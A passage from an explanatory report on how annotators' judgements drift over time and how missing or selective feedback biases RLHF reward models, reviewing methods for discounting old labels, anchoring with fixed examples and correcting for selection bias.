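| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | People preferred the same answer in 68.0% of pairs | None reported |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | 44 inconsistent repeats differed by 35 points out of 100 on average | None, because the cases were selected for inconsistency |
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | Trust ratings changed in 40 of 71 conversations, and 32 of these fell | Some, after people had used or checked the answers |

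Noise alone could produce 68% agreement after three days, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of people changed their preferences. If a person picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, the chance of the same choice twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The kidney study's upper figure, a 20% rate of departing from one's usual choice, also implies about 68% agreement.

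In the memory study, people repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first rated "much better" but only 58.6% of those rated "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones, it could easily be due to chance. The researchers nonetheless tested their reward model only on strong preferences. Anthropic and Meta dropped weak preferences from training, and the inconsistency of such preferences gives some reason to do so. But a slight preference recorded yesterday may be just as unreliable as an old one, so this is not a reason to drop old labels in particular.

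Harder choices were also less stable in the kidney study, where people were most consistent when almost every detail favoured one patient. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Some of the inconsistency may therefore have been more than noise, since a constant level of noise should have had the same effect however long the gap was.

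Some participants came to rely on fewer details over the sessions. They might have been tired and ignored information that they would normally consider important, or practice might have helped them work out what they cared about. A developer would want to follow the later choices if practice explains the change, but not if tiredness does. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

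A Bradley–Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable in both their repeated choices and their fitted models than for those who were stable in both. For the unstable group, errors also tended to grow with the number of choices made since training. The study covered at most two weeks, so it can't show how much judgements change over the months or years between two feedback formats.

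The evidence from Zhang and colleagues is stronger for instability in their scientists' judgements than for the drift the researchers describe. The 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes zero. Individual ratings varied so much that only a change of more than about 4.4 points on the 10-point scale would be convincing evidence that one person's view had changed. The researchers also found no significant change in how much weight the scientists gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

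Zhang and colleagues then tested whether tuning an AI system to the first ratings led to lasting improvement. The tuned system chose new ideas for the second round, and these scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. But the unchanged idea, which each scientist rated in both rounds, gained 0.44 points. After subtracting each scientist's change on that idea, the researchers found a loss of 0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The apparent improvement may therefore have come from more generous ratings. It may still have been real, because the correction depends on one noisy pair of ratings per person and the interval includes gains larger than 0.29.

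Some ratings may not reflect a preference at all. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The user had written "Hello" and the chatbot had offered help. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases, the content offered no plausible basis for a stable opinion. In another 14, people probably formed a view on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer could seem balanced or evasive.

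These cases show how extreme the inconsistency can be. A broader count gives some idea of how common it is. Among 683 pairs of ratings that the same person gave to identical or nearly identical exchanges, 136 (about 20%) differed by at least 15 points.

Noise can bias an average rating even when nobody's standards change. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Careless answers could have this effect by pulling high ratings toward the middle, although inconsistent people may also be more permissive. So if a developer screens annotators for consistency only in the new batch, the average harm rating could rise.

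Annotators can also get better at the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified social influence techniques in the same texts before and after a long annotation task. Their two sets of labels agreed only moderately, with an average score of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405, but agreement between non-experts did not. The experts may have learned something. If so, their later labels would be better, and perfect consistency would have meant that they hadn't improved.

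People also revise their judgements when they learn new information. One participant in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. The fall in trust ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it was the only significant result among five qualities, and the study had only eight participants. In such cases, the later judgement is better because the person knows more, so a recent label from someone who had not yet checked the answer has no advantage over an old one.

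### Whether annotators' working conditions shift their judgements

Some annotators spend hours reading about abuse, violence or suicide, and this might affect which answers they prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that prolonged distress could make annotators favour answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. The paper presents this "rater-state bias" as a hypothesis, without direct evidence that it has affected any reward model. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers.

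If the bias exists, collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove it. Suppose, hypothetically, that annotators would normally split evenly between two answers, but distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting one. If 20% of the labels come from distressed annotators, the comforting answer wins 53% of comparisons (50 + 0.2 × 15), and a Bradley–Terry model scores it about 0.12 higher than the other answer. Even a bias this small, if consistent, could give comforting answers an advantage across many prompts.

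Shared working conditions would also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. If annotators work in groups of 200 and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of an average is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9 times what it would be for independent judgements. An average over 1,000 annotators would then be only as precise as one over about 48 independent annotators. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels.

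A company with records of each annotator's work could test the hypothesis by checking whether the preference for comforting answers grows with time on task or recent exposure to distressing prompts, after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions. Stable preferences after these adjustments would weaken the hypothesis. A link with exposure would support it, but proving that distress was the cause would take a controlled study.

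Outsiders can only look for traces in finished models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit with 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and requests on the border between emotional support and safety refusal. Researchers would collect at least five answers per prompt from each model and measure, among other things, how soon an answer validates the user's feelings and how much it turns to practical help. If the hypothesis is right, strong, early validation will appear mainly in answers to distressed users, whereas a general preference for warmth would affect neutral answers too.

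The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, to check whether the measures work. It could not show that distressed annotators caused any difference between the stages. It would not even test the direct effect of human annotators' working conditions, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the newly generated comparisons used in Tulu's preference training.

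Rater-state bias could easily be mistaken for preference drift, since the same people would judge the same answers differently on the same form. But it would depend on annotators' working conditions rather than the age of their labels. If a developer switched to detailed feedback and also gave annotators longer shifts or more distressing material, the recent labels could be more biased than the old ones.

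## Weighting feedback by age and anchoring it to fixed examples

Deleting old feedback is an extreme form of weighting by age, where labels from before a cutoff date get a weight of 0 and later ones get a weight of 1. A developer can also lower the weights gradually as labels age, or keep all the labels and correct for changes in people's judgements. The best choice depends on how fast judgements change and whether they all change in the same way.

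### How many labels to keep

Suppose a developer trains on only the n most recent labels. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the choice of n as a trade-off between two errors. The statistical error comes from having too few labels, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The drift error comes from labels that reflect earlier conditions, and can grow in proportion to n. In simple form,

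error ≤ a/√n + δn,

where a reflects how noisy the labels are and how much there is to learn from them, and δ is the most that judgements can drift from one label to the next. The bound is lowest where its derivative with respect to n is zero:

−a/(2n^(3/2)) + δ = 0, so n = (a/2δ)^(2/3).

With a = 1, this gives:

| Drift per label (δ) | Best number of labels | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 6,300 | 0.019 |
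| 10⁻⁷ | 29,000 | 0.009 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 136,000 | 0.004 |

Small mistakes in choosing n raise the bound only a little. Using half the best number of labels raises it by 11%, and using twice the best number raises it by 14%. Larger mistakes matter more: using a tenth of the best number roughly doubles the bound, and using ten times the best number multiplies it by 3.5.

Because δ is drift per label, the best window depends on how quickly labels arrive. In Chen and colleagues' Arena data for 2024, visitors cast about 156,000 votes a month on unchanged models, and the share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, so δ is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per vote. For this share, a is about 0.38, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 17%. The best window is then about 13,000 votes, or two and a half days of voting. A company with the same monthly drift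 but only 10,000 labels a month should keep about 2,100 labels, or about six days' worth.

A reward model has to learn much more than a single rate, so its a is larger and its best window is longer. Raising a from 1 to 10 makes the best window 4.6 times as long. Developers will rarely know a or δ for a real reward model, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for setting a cutoff.

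The bound assumes labels are independent and covers the worst case, where every small change goes in the same direction. If judgements move back and forth, older labels stay closer to current ones and a longer window is better. The bound also counts changes in the mix of prompts and answers as drift, though these are often harmless to a reward model.

Mazzetto and Upfal consider it unrealistic to assume a known limit on drift, and prove that an algorithm can do almost as well without one. The algorithm starts with the latest label and doubles the window as long as the results from the latest n labels and the latest 2n differ by no more than noise could explain. It compares the two samples by finding the largest disagreement between them across all the models under consideration, which is unlikely to be practical for a large neural network. A developer could imitate the idea by training reward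 models on the last month, two months, four months and so on, and testing each on the newest labels.

### Discounting labels by age

A cutoff gives full weight to a label from one day and none to a label from the day before. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, instead reduce the weights gradually. Their method, Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimization (NS-DPO), adapts DPO to preferences that change over time:

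1. Each answer's score r depends on the time t, so the chance that someone prefers A to B is σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t)).
2. The method estimates only the scores for the present time, T. It fits them to all the labels, but multiplies the loss for a label from time t by γ^(T−t−1), where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.
3. It replaces the difference in scores with DPO's own measure, βΔ, where Δ is the chosen answer's gain in log-probability minus the rejected answer's. The loss is the sum over all pairs of −γ^(T−t−1) log σ(βΔ).

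With γ = 0.95, a label from the latest time step has weight 1, one from 14 steps earlier about 0.5, and one from 50 steps earlier 0.08. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary DPO. A developer who stops after the second step gets a discounted Bradley–Terry loss for training a reward model.

Son and colleagues prove an error bound for models that are linear in a fixed set of d features. If B is the total drift in the true parameters and n the number of labels, the model's shortfall from the best possible one is at most proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

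d × √B × n^(−1/4).

To achieve this, the developer sets γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), so more drift means a heavier discount. The developer must know B and have labels from every time step. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels if B stays fixed, compared with 4 times as many at the usual n^(−1/2) rate for unchanging preferences. If judgements keep drifting at a steady pace, B grows with the length of the history and the bound does not shrink.

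The researchers simulated all the drift in their experiments. In the simplest experiment, 2,000 choices covered 100 time steps, and the preferences behind them changed gradually during the middle third. NS-DPO predicted current preferences with over 80% accuracy for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.97, while ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding window covering only the final third did about as well by the end of training, but longer windows included conflicting labels and did worse.

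The other experiments used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

| Simulated change | Accuracy of NS-DPO on current preferences |
|---|---|
| Labels switch from one reward model's choices to another's | Up to about 20 points above methods without a discount |
| Survey opinions shift from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Above 60%, against about 55% without a discount |
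| Labels shift gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | More than 10 points above ordinary DPO |
| No change | About the same as ordinary DPO |

Discounting helped most when preferences changed late and on most pairs. If the switch comes at step 81 of 100, 20% of the labels are up to date, but with γ = 0.95 they have about 65% of the total weight. In the test that switched between reward models, discounting made little difference when preferences reversed on 70% or fewer of the pairs. Real preferences may rarely change that much, since choices between answers on Arena were steady in 2024.

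Son and colleagues also tried adding the time step to each prompt so that the model could learn the change itself, but this did not help meaningfully on the survey data.

### When the discount is wrong or only some judgements change

The discount must be heavy enough to keep outdated labels from dominating, but light enough to leave the model enough examples to learn from. By the earlier rule of thumb for weighted samples, 10,000 labels spread over 100 time steps have an effective size of about 3,900 at γ = 0.95 and 570 at γ = 0.7. Heavy discounts did little harm in Son and colleagues' simplest experiment, but the model there had only eight parameters to learn. For sudden changes between helpfulness and safety, they set γ with a formula that uses the date of the change, which a developer would seldom know in advance.

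*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) found a similar trade-off in predicting how hard each prompt currently is for a model in training. Moderately discounting older results worked better than counting all results equally or using only the current ones. For mathematics problems, where conditions were fairly stable, the researchers turned discounting off.

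A single discount also works poorly when some preferences change faster than others. Suppose the preference for short answers drifts by 10⁻⁶ per label and the preference for correct ones by 10⁻⁸. With a = 1, the best windows are 6,300 and 136,000 labels, respectively. Compared with their best values, the error bound for correctness is about three times as large if both preferences use the shorter window, and the bound for length is about seven times as large if both use the longer one.

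Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose selective forgetting in *PEARL*. Their system picks one of four chatbot answers for a user, receives a rating for only that answer, and updates a small reward model. It also tracks how certain it is about different combinations of user and answer features. When a prediction is surprisingly wrong, the system becomes less certain about that combination and explores alternatives, but its certainty about other combinations stays mostly the same. They calculate that if only 5 of 128 directions in the feature space have changed, this requires adding about 1/25 as much uncertainty as forgetting everything equally.

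They tested the system on PRISM's human ratings, reversing all the ratings of some users after initial training. The table shows average ratings of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they reversed the ratings of half the users.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Same system without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Always pick the answer with the highest predicted rating, with updates | 0.601 |
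| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| No updates after initial training | 0.541 |

When preferences did not reverse, PEARL scored 0.681 and the method that always picked the highest predicted rating scored 0.684, so selective forgetting lowered the score only slightly.

The results only indirectly support weighting old labels selectively. Reversing a user's ratings changes all of their preferences at once, so the test did not cover users who change their minds about length but not correctness. PEARL's forgetting also applies to its certainty, which guides exploration, and not to the labels. Its reward model trained on at most the 2,000 most recent ratings during the online phase.

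### Modelling the change in Netflix ratings

Recommendation researchers faced the same problem well before RLHF. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) studied more than 100 million ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 movies from the end of 1999 to the end of 2005. The average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6 in early 2004.

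One possible explanation was that newer customers were less discerning than early adopters. Koren rejected it because people who had been rating movies since before 2003 also gave higher ratings from early 2004.

Netflix might also have become better at matching people with movies they would like. Koren tested this with a model that splits each predicted rating into a baseline and a match. The baseline covers how generous the user is and how popular the movie is, and the match covers how well the movie suits the user's tastes. The match part rose steadily from early 2004, which supports this explanation.

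But the baseline also jumped once at about the same time, so people seem to have become more generous in general. Koren suggests that Netflix might have changed the wording beside the stars, for example from "superb movie" to "loved it" for five stars, but he had no record of this. If that was the cause, the jump was measurement drift, and part of the rise in ratings did not reflect people's taste in movies.

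Koren tried giving older movie ratings less weight, at various exponential rates and in two kinds of model. Predictions improved as the discount became lighter and were best with no discount, even though users' tastes and use of the rating scale changed over time. Many old preferences persisted, and old ratings also helped identify which movies were alike. If someone rated two movies similarly in the same week of 2001, that is evidence that the movies are related, even if the person's tastes have since changed.

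Koren kept the old ratings and added the changes over time to the model. The table shows how this improved predictions made with the baseline alone, measured by root mean squared error in stars.

| Changes included in the baseline | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9799 |
| Movies' popularity | 0.9771 |
| Movies' popularity and gradual changes in users' generosity | 0.9731 |
| The same, plus each user's generosity on each day | 0.9605 |

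The daily adjustments gave the largest gain, since the ratings a person gave on one day tended to cluster around a single value. In a full model that also included people's tastes, accounting for change over time reduced the error from 0.8911 to 0.8799.

Koren's results are stronger evidence about real drift than Son and colleagues' simulations, and they support keeping old data. But a recommender has to learn each customer's tastes from relatively few ratings, so it can't easily spare any. A reward model that pools everyone's judgements may have enough recent data to do without the old. Its old labels may also conflict more sharply with new ones, especially after a change in annotation guidelines.

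*Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which trains AI agents on scores that people give in real time, offers a simpler way to keep old ratings. It turns scores into preferences by comparing only those given close together, when the person's standards were probably about the same. A window of 10 scores yields 45 comparisons, and the method treats differences of less than 5% of the scale as no preference. A developer could do the same with chatbot ratings if annotators rated several answers to the same prompt in one session.

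### Measuring drift with fixed examples

Koren's approach can be adapted to thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels by adding a term for each month:

P(thumbs-up) = σ(r(answer) + c(month)).

Here r is the answer's score, and c is how lenient people are in that month. If every month's answers come from a new model, the two are hard to tell apart, because raising the scores of all the March answers by 1 and lowering c(March) by 1 leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

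Anchor items solve this problem. They are fixed outputs that people judge again in each period, so a change in the outputs' approval rate reflects a change in how people judge. A developer can use that change to estimate c and then learn from labels of all ages.

Chen and colleagues tested this idea on Arena, using unchanged models as anchors instead of fixed answers. They selected the 18 fixed models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how much the share of "both are bad" votes changed from month to month on pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those changes from the share on the model's own pairs. For instance, if the share rose by 6 points on other pairs and from 15% to 22% on the model's own, 1 point of the rise would remain.

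Before the correction, the share rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was statistically significant for 17 of the 18 models. After it, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, with three models still showing a significant upward trend and one a significant downward trend. Each model's correction was estimated without its own pairs, so the result shows that most of the drift was common to the models.

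Because fixed models still receive new prompts, Chen and colleagues recommend fixed pairs of prompts and answers as a stricter anchor. They also suggest asking people which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. Since users' needs may really have changed, they suggest reporting ratings with and without the correction.

### What anchors cannot correct

An average correction can introduce errors if drift differs between topics. Suppose rejections rise by 4 points for coding answers and not at all for creative writing. If half of the anchors come from each, the estimated month effect is 2 points. After the correction, coding still appears 2 points worse, and creative writing appears 2 points better. The same can happen with attributes if annotators become stricter about correctness but not about tone. Separate corrections for each topic or attribute would fix this, but each needs enough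 anchors.

A month effect also doesn't change the predicted choice between two answers, because it adds the same amount to both scores and leaves their difference unchanged. If people come to prefer shorter answers, the developer needs anchor pairs that differ in length and has to let the effect of length change over time.

The correction adds noise. With 1,000 anchor judgements in each of two periods and a rejection rate of about 17%, the standard error of the estimated change is about 1.7 points. All the labels from a month share this error, so collecting more ordinary labels does not reduce it. Anchoring is therefore a poor way to estimate today's overall rejection rate, which 10,000 recent labels would give to within about 0.4 points. It is more useful for learning which answers people reject, because an error in the month effect shifts all of that month's answers together.

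*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to deal with annotator drift. A developer would have to put the same anchors through the ordinary labelling process at regular intervals, without marking them as tests. With about 2,800 judgements per period, a 2-point change in the rejection rate, roughly a month's drift at Arena's pace, equals two standard errors. With quarterly checks, the expected change is nearly 6 points, so about 340 judgements would be enough. Checking ten topics separately would take ten times as many.

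The anchors should cover the main topics and include borderline answers, because people may keep rejecting terrible answers and accepting excellent ones even as their standards change. Annotators would need to give the anchors every kind of label the developer wants to correct, including attribute scores. Questions about current events make poor anchors, because people will reject an outdated answer even if they have not become stricter.

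Anchors also need replacing when annotators begin to recognise them or the answers become too dated to be informative. The old and new sets should overlap for at least one period, because otherwise the developer cannot connect the new measurements to the old ones. Similarly, when the feedback form changes, annotators should judge the anchors on both forms at about the same time, so that the developer can separate the effect of the form from a change in people's preferences.

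## When the presence of a label depends on the judgement

Discounting and anchoring correct for changes in how people judge, but they work only on labels that exist. When people choose whether to give feedback, that choice can depend on what their judgement would be. The labels the developer receives can then be misleading, even if they are recent and detailed.

### Who clicks a thumb

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 800 of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users leave a rating 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time. The developer receives 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, which suggests an approval rate of 44% when the true rate is 80%.

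Dividing each count by its propensity, the chance that such a user leaves a rating, corrects the error. The 16 thumbs-up stand for 16/0.02 = 800 satisfied users and the 20 thumbs-down for 20/0.10 = 200 dissatisfied ones. But to find out that satisfied users rate 2% of the time, the developer has to know how many of them stayed silent, which the ratings do not show. The developer would have received the same counts if only 500 of the 1,000 answers had satisfied people, with satisfied users rating 3.2% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%. From the counts alone, the developer can tell only that at least 16 answers satisfied and at least 20 did not, so the true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 98%.

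A reward model can rank answers correctly even when the approval rate in its training data is wrong. Suppose dissatisfied users are five times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating, regardless of the answer. For every answer, the odds of a thumbs-up among the ratings are then a fifth of the odds among all users. A logistic model trained on the ratings scores every answer too low by the same amount, about 1.6 (ln 5), so the order of the answers stays correct.

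The order can change when the answer affects who rates it. Suppose the chatbot also has a flattering style that satisfies fewer people but makes satisfied users twice as likely to click.

| Style | Answers that satisfy | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Apparent approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 800 of 1,000 | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| Flattering | 700 of 1,000 | 28 | 30 | 48% |

A reward model trained on these ratings would favour the flattering style, and more ratings of the same kind would only strengthen that preference. Optional critiques carry the same risk, so a developer who trains only on critiqued answers can get the wrong ranking even if every critique is accurate.

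### Dropping weak preferences

Developers can also create informative missingness themselves. Suppose annotators compare answers A and B, and their votes split as follows.

| Vote | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
| A much better | 10% |
| A slightly better | 50% |
| B slightly better | 10% |
| B much better | 30% |

A wins 60 to 40, and a Bradley–Terry model trained on all the votes scores A about 0.41 higher. If the developer drops the slight preferences, as Meta did for Llama 3, B wins 30 to 10 and the model scores B about 1.10 higher. The filter reverses the result because only a sixth of A's supporters prefer it strongly, compared with three quarters of B's. If strong preferences were equally common on both sides, the filter would not change the ratio.

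One reply is that strong preferences deserve more weight. If a strong preference counts w times as much as a slight one, A gets 10w + 50 and B gets 30w + 10, so B wins whenever w is above 2. With the weight of 3 that NVIDIA gave its strongest preferences, B would win by 100 to 80. That margin is still far smaller than the 3 to 1 produced by dropping the slight preferences, which gives them no weight at all.

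Whether B should win depends on why its supporters feel strongly. A may read a little better but contain a factual error that only 30% of annotators noticed, in which case the strong minority is right. Or the two answers may differ in political tone, and the minority may care more about politics. The grades alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases, but written justifications might be.

Another reply is that slight preferences are noisier, and the repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* give this some support. But noise alone would not produce this split. Random votes should fall about equally on each side, so roughly 20 of the 60 slight votes could be random (the 10 for B and a matching 10 for A). Removing those 20 still leaves A ahead by 50 to 30 overall. The noise argument is stronger for pairs on which slight votes divide almost evenly, but there the slight votes are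 mostly evidence that the answers are close, which is also worth teaching the reward model.

Unlike with thumbs, the developer here still has the discarded labels and can compare reward models trained with and without them. The test set for this comparison needs to include slight preferences, because a test set with only strong preferences would count B as the correct answer.

### Weighting by the chance of feedback

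*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes from ordinary use. People sometimes click by mistake, and they are more likely to respond to answers they feel strongly about. To correct for this, CausalRM adjusts the loss for mistaken clicks and weights each label by the inverse of the probability that the user would give feedback on that answer.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, set out the same combination for recommender systems, and three of them later worked on CausalRM. Their method has three steps:

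1. Estimate p̂, the chance that an item with given features receives a rating.
2. Replace the ordinary loss ℓ for each rating with a corrected loss ℓ̃ that allows for mistakes.
3. Add up ℓ̃/p̂ over the rated items, and divide by the number of all items, rated or not.

Let a be the chance that a satisfied rater clicks thumbs-down by mistake, and b the chance that a dissatisfied rater clicks thumbs-up. The corrected loss for a recorded thumbs-up is

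ℓ̃(up) = [(1 − b) ℓ(up) − a ℓ(down)] / (1 − a − b),

and the formula for a thumbs-down swaps the roles of up and down and of a and b. If both error rates are 10%, ℓ̃(up) = 1.125 ℓ(up) − 0.125 ℓ(down). Among satisfied raters, 90% click correctly and 10% do not, and their corrected losses average out to exactly ℓ(up), the loss without mistakes.

Li and colleagues estimate a and b by assuming that at least one item is certain to please and at least one is certain to displease. If the highest predicted chance of a positive rating for any item is 0.9, the remaining 0.1 must come from mistakes, so a = 10%. The lowest predicted chance gives b in the same way. The correction therefore depends on a model's two most extreme predictions, which are often among its least reliable.

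The weights have a more basic limit. Li and colleagues note that people are less likely to rate things they dislike, but define the propensity as a function of recorded features only. If the 1,000 answers in the thumbs example all have the same recorded features, each gets a propensity of 3.6%. Every rating then counts about 28 times, and estimated approval stays at 44%. CausalRM likewise defines the propensity as the chance of feedback "for a given response", which doesn't account for two users who react differently to the same response and so differ in how likely they are to click.

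Weighting works if the features reveal the reaction. If the developer can tell the 800 satisfying answers from the 200 others by their text, the estimated propensities are 2% and 10%, and weighting recovers the true satisfaction rate of 80%. But in that case the labelled answers differ from the full set only in their mix, which a sufficiently flexible reward model can handle without weights. Propensities based on features therefore correct this milder problem, but not the bias that arises when labelling depends on a judgement the features don't reveal.

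CausalRM improved the safety of language models trained against its reward models, with reported gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how chatbots handle harmful requests. These gains come from the whole method, so they do not show that its weights work when the presence of a label depends on the judgement.

Large weights also add noise. In the thumbs example, each thumbs-up counts 50 times, so one extra click adds 50 satisfied users to the estimate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which ranks language models, reduces this noise by using an AI judge's predictions to account for part of the variation. It weights the predictions separately for each pair of models, so they have little effect where the judge is inaccurate.

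### Using a small trusted sample

A single error rate for all answers may be unrealistic. People seldom misjudge an answer that moves a meeting to the wrong time, but they may disagree about whether a practical answer is better than a sympathetic one. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates error rates separately for each answer. Noisy labels alone are generally not enough to estimate these rates, so the method also needs a small set of trusted labels, for instance from experts or repeated annotation.

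CleanRM corrects each noisy label using estimated error rates. It then adjusts the rates until the corrected labels match the trusted labels on similar answers. Finally, it trains the reward model with the corrected loss ℓ̃.

The researchers tested the method on three datasets by keeping 5% of the training labels as a trusted set and flipping some of the rest. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model's predictions explain. On HelpSteer, a model trained directly on the noisy labels had an R² of −0.19, worse than always predicting the average. Using a single estimated error rate raised this to 0.10, and using separate rates raised it to 0.34. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off once the trusted set reached about 3% of the training data.

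These tests did not cover missing feedback, because every item had a label, but the same algebra could correct for it. In the thumbs example, a developer could act as if 44% of satisfied users had clicked thumbs-down by mistake. The expected share of thumbs-up would then be 0.8 × 0.56, or about 44%, as observed, and reversing the calculation gives 80%. The correction is right even though the error rate is fictitious, because the true answer comes from the trusted sample.

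This works only if the developer draws the trusted sample from all answers, including unrated ones. If experts checked only rated answers, they would confirm that 16 of 36 were satisfying, and the correction would leave the estimate unchanged.

### Feedback that records only approval

Some feedback has no negative form. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't copy it may have disliked it or had no use for a copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose ImplicitRM for such data in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They assume people copy an answer only if they are both satisfied and inclined to act, which gives four groups.

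| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Copies | Does not copy |
| Dissatisfied | Does not copy | Does not copy |

A copy shows which group a user belongs to. For everyone else, ImplicitRM works with probabilities, and repeats three steps during training:

1. One small network, the reward model, estimates the chance p that the answer satisfied the user. Another estimates the chance t that the user was inclined to act. Both take their input from the same language model.
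2. For each uncopied answer, the method calculates the probability of each of the three remaining groups. The chance that the user was satisfied is p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).
3. Each network trains on these probabilities as if they were labels.

Suppose p = 0.8 and t = 0.25, so people copy 20% of such answers. The chance that an uncopied answer satisfied the user is then (0.8 × 0.75) / 0.8 = 75%. The reward model treats it as 75% positive and 25% negative, whereas a simple classifier would treat it as entirely negative.

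ImplicitRM allows labels to be missing because of the judgement, since dissatisfied users never copy an answer. Its derivation assumes that, given the answer, a user's inclination to act is independent of their satisfaction. This assumption matters less than it seems because dissatisfied users leave no copy whatever their inclination, so only the inclination of satisfied users affects the data.

The harder problem is separating p from t. The copy rate gives only their product, and 0.2 could equally be 0.4 × 0.5. With those values, an uncopied answer has a 25% chance of having satisfied the user. Averaging over copied and uncopied answers gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, the value of p the method started with. Training therefore leaves p at 0.4 instead of moving it to 0.8. The equations are also symmetric in the two networks, so swapping satisfaction and inclination would explain the copies equally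 well.

Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but the copies alone do not guarantee that they are. Something else has to separate the two quantities, such as the networks' starting values, limits on what each network can learn, or outside data on how often satisfied people copy.

In experiments, ImplicitRM did well on simulated copies made from three datasets with known labels. The table shows R² on the true labels.

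| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied answers count as negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best of the 14 other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The best existing methods, which also allow for satisfied users who give no feedback, achieved most of the same improvement over the simple classifier. The improvement was largest when feedback was rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the simple classifier was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of satisfying answers and 0.10 when they copied 90%.

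The simulation left out the main difficulty of real feedback, which is that people copy some kinds of satisfying answer more often than others, such as code more often than conversation. The researchers set the chance of action to 1 for satisfying answers and 0.5 for the others, then randomly added or removed copies to reach the desired rate. The lower chance for unsatisfying answers had no effect, because those answers are never copied. The results therefore support the allowance for satisfied users who take no action more than they support the correction for uneven copying.

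### Adding knowledge of how people rate

Another approach uses outside knowledge about who leaves ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, do this for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at Cisco. They cite a deployed chatbot with 34% approval in its raw ratings and an estimated 83% after correction.

Their method groups conversations by topic. Within each topic, let q be the share of satisfying answers, and r₊ and r₋ the chances that satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating. With n answers, the expected counts are

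thumbs-up = n × q × r₊
thumbs-down = n × (1 − q) × r₋.

These two equations have three unknowns, so Morandi and Viswanathan add prior distributions, which describe how plausible different values are before anyone looks at the ratings. They centre r₊ on 7% and the ratio r₋/r₊ on 2.5, with a wide spread around both, and make no comparable assumption about q. A Bayesian model then combines these priors with the counts, pools information across topics, and weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings.

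The researchers tested the method on 10,232 UltraFeedback answers across 18 topics, counting an answer as satisfying if GPT-4 scored it at least 7 out of 10. They then simulated ratings in which dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

| Method | Estimated approval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 26% | – |
| Inverse-propensity weights by topic | 38% | – |
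| Separate rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users, weak priors | 30% | 14–53% |
| Same, with priors on how people rate | 55% | 38–72% |
| True value | 62% | – |

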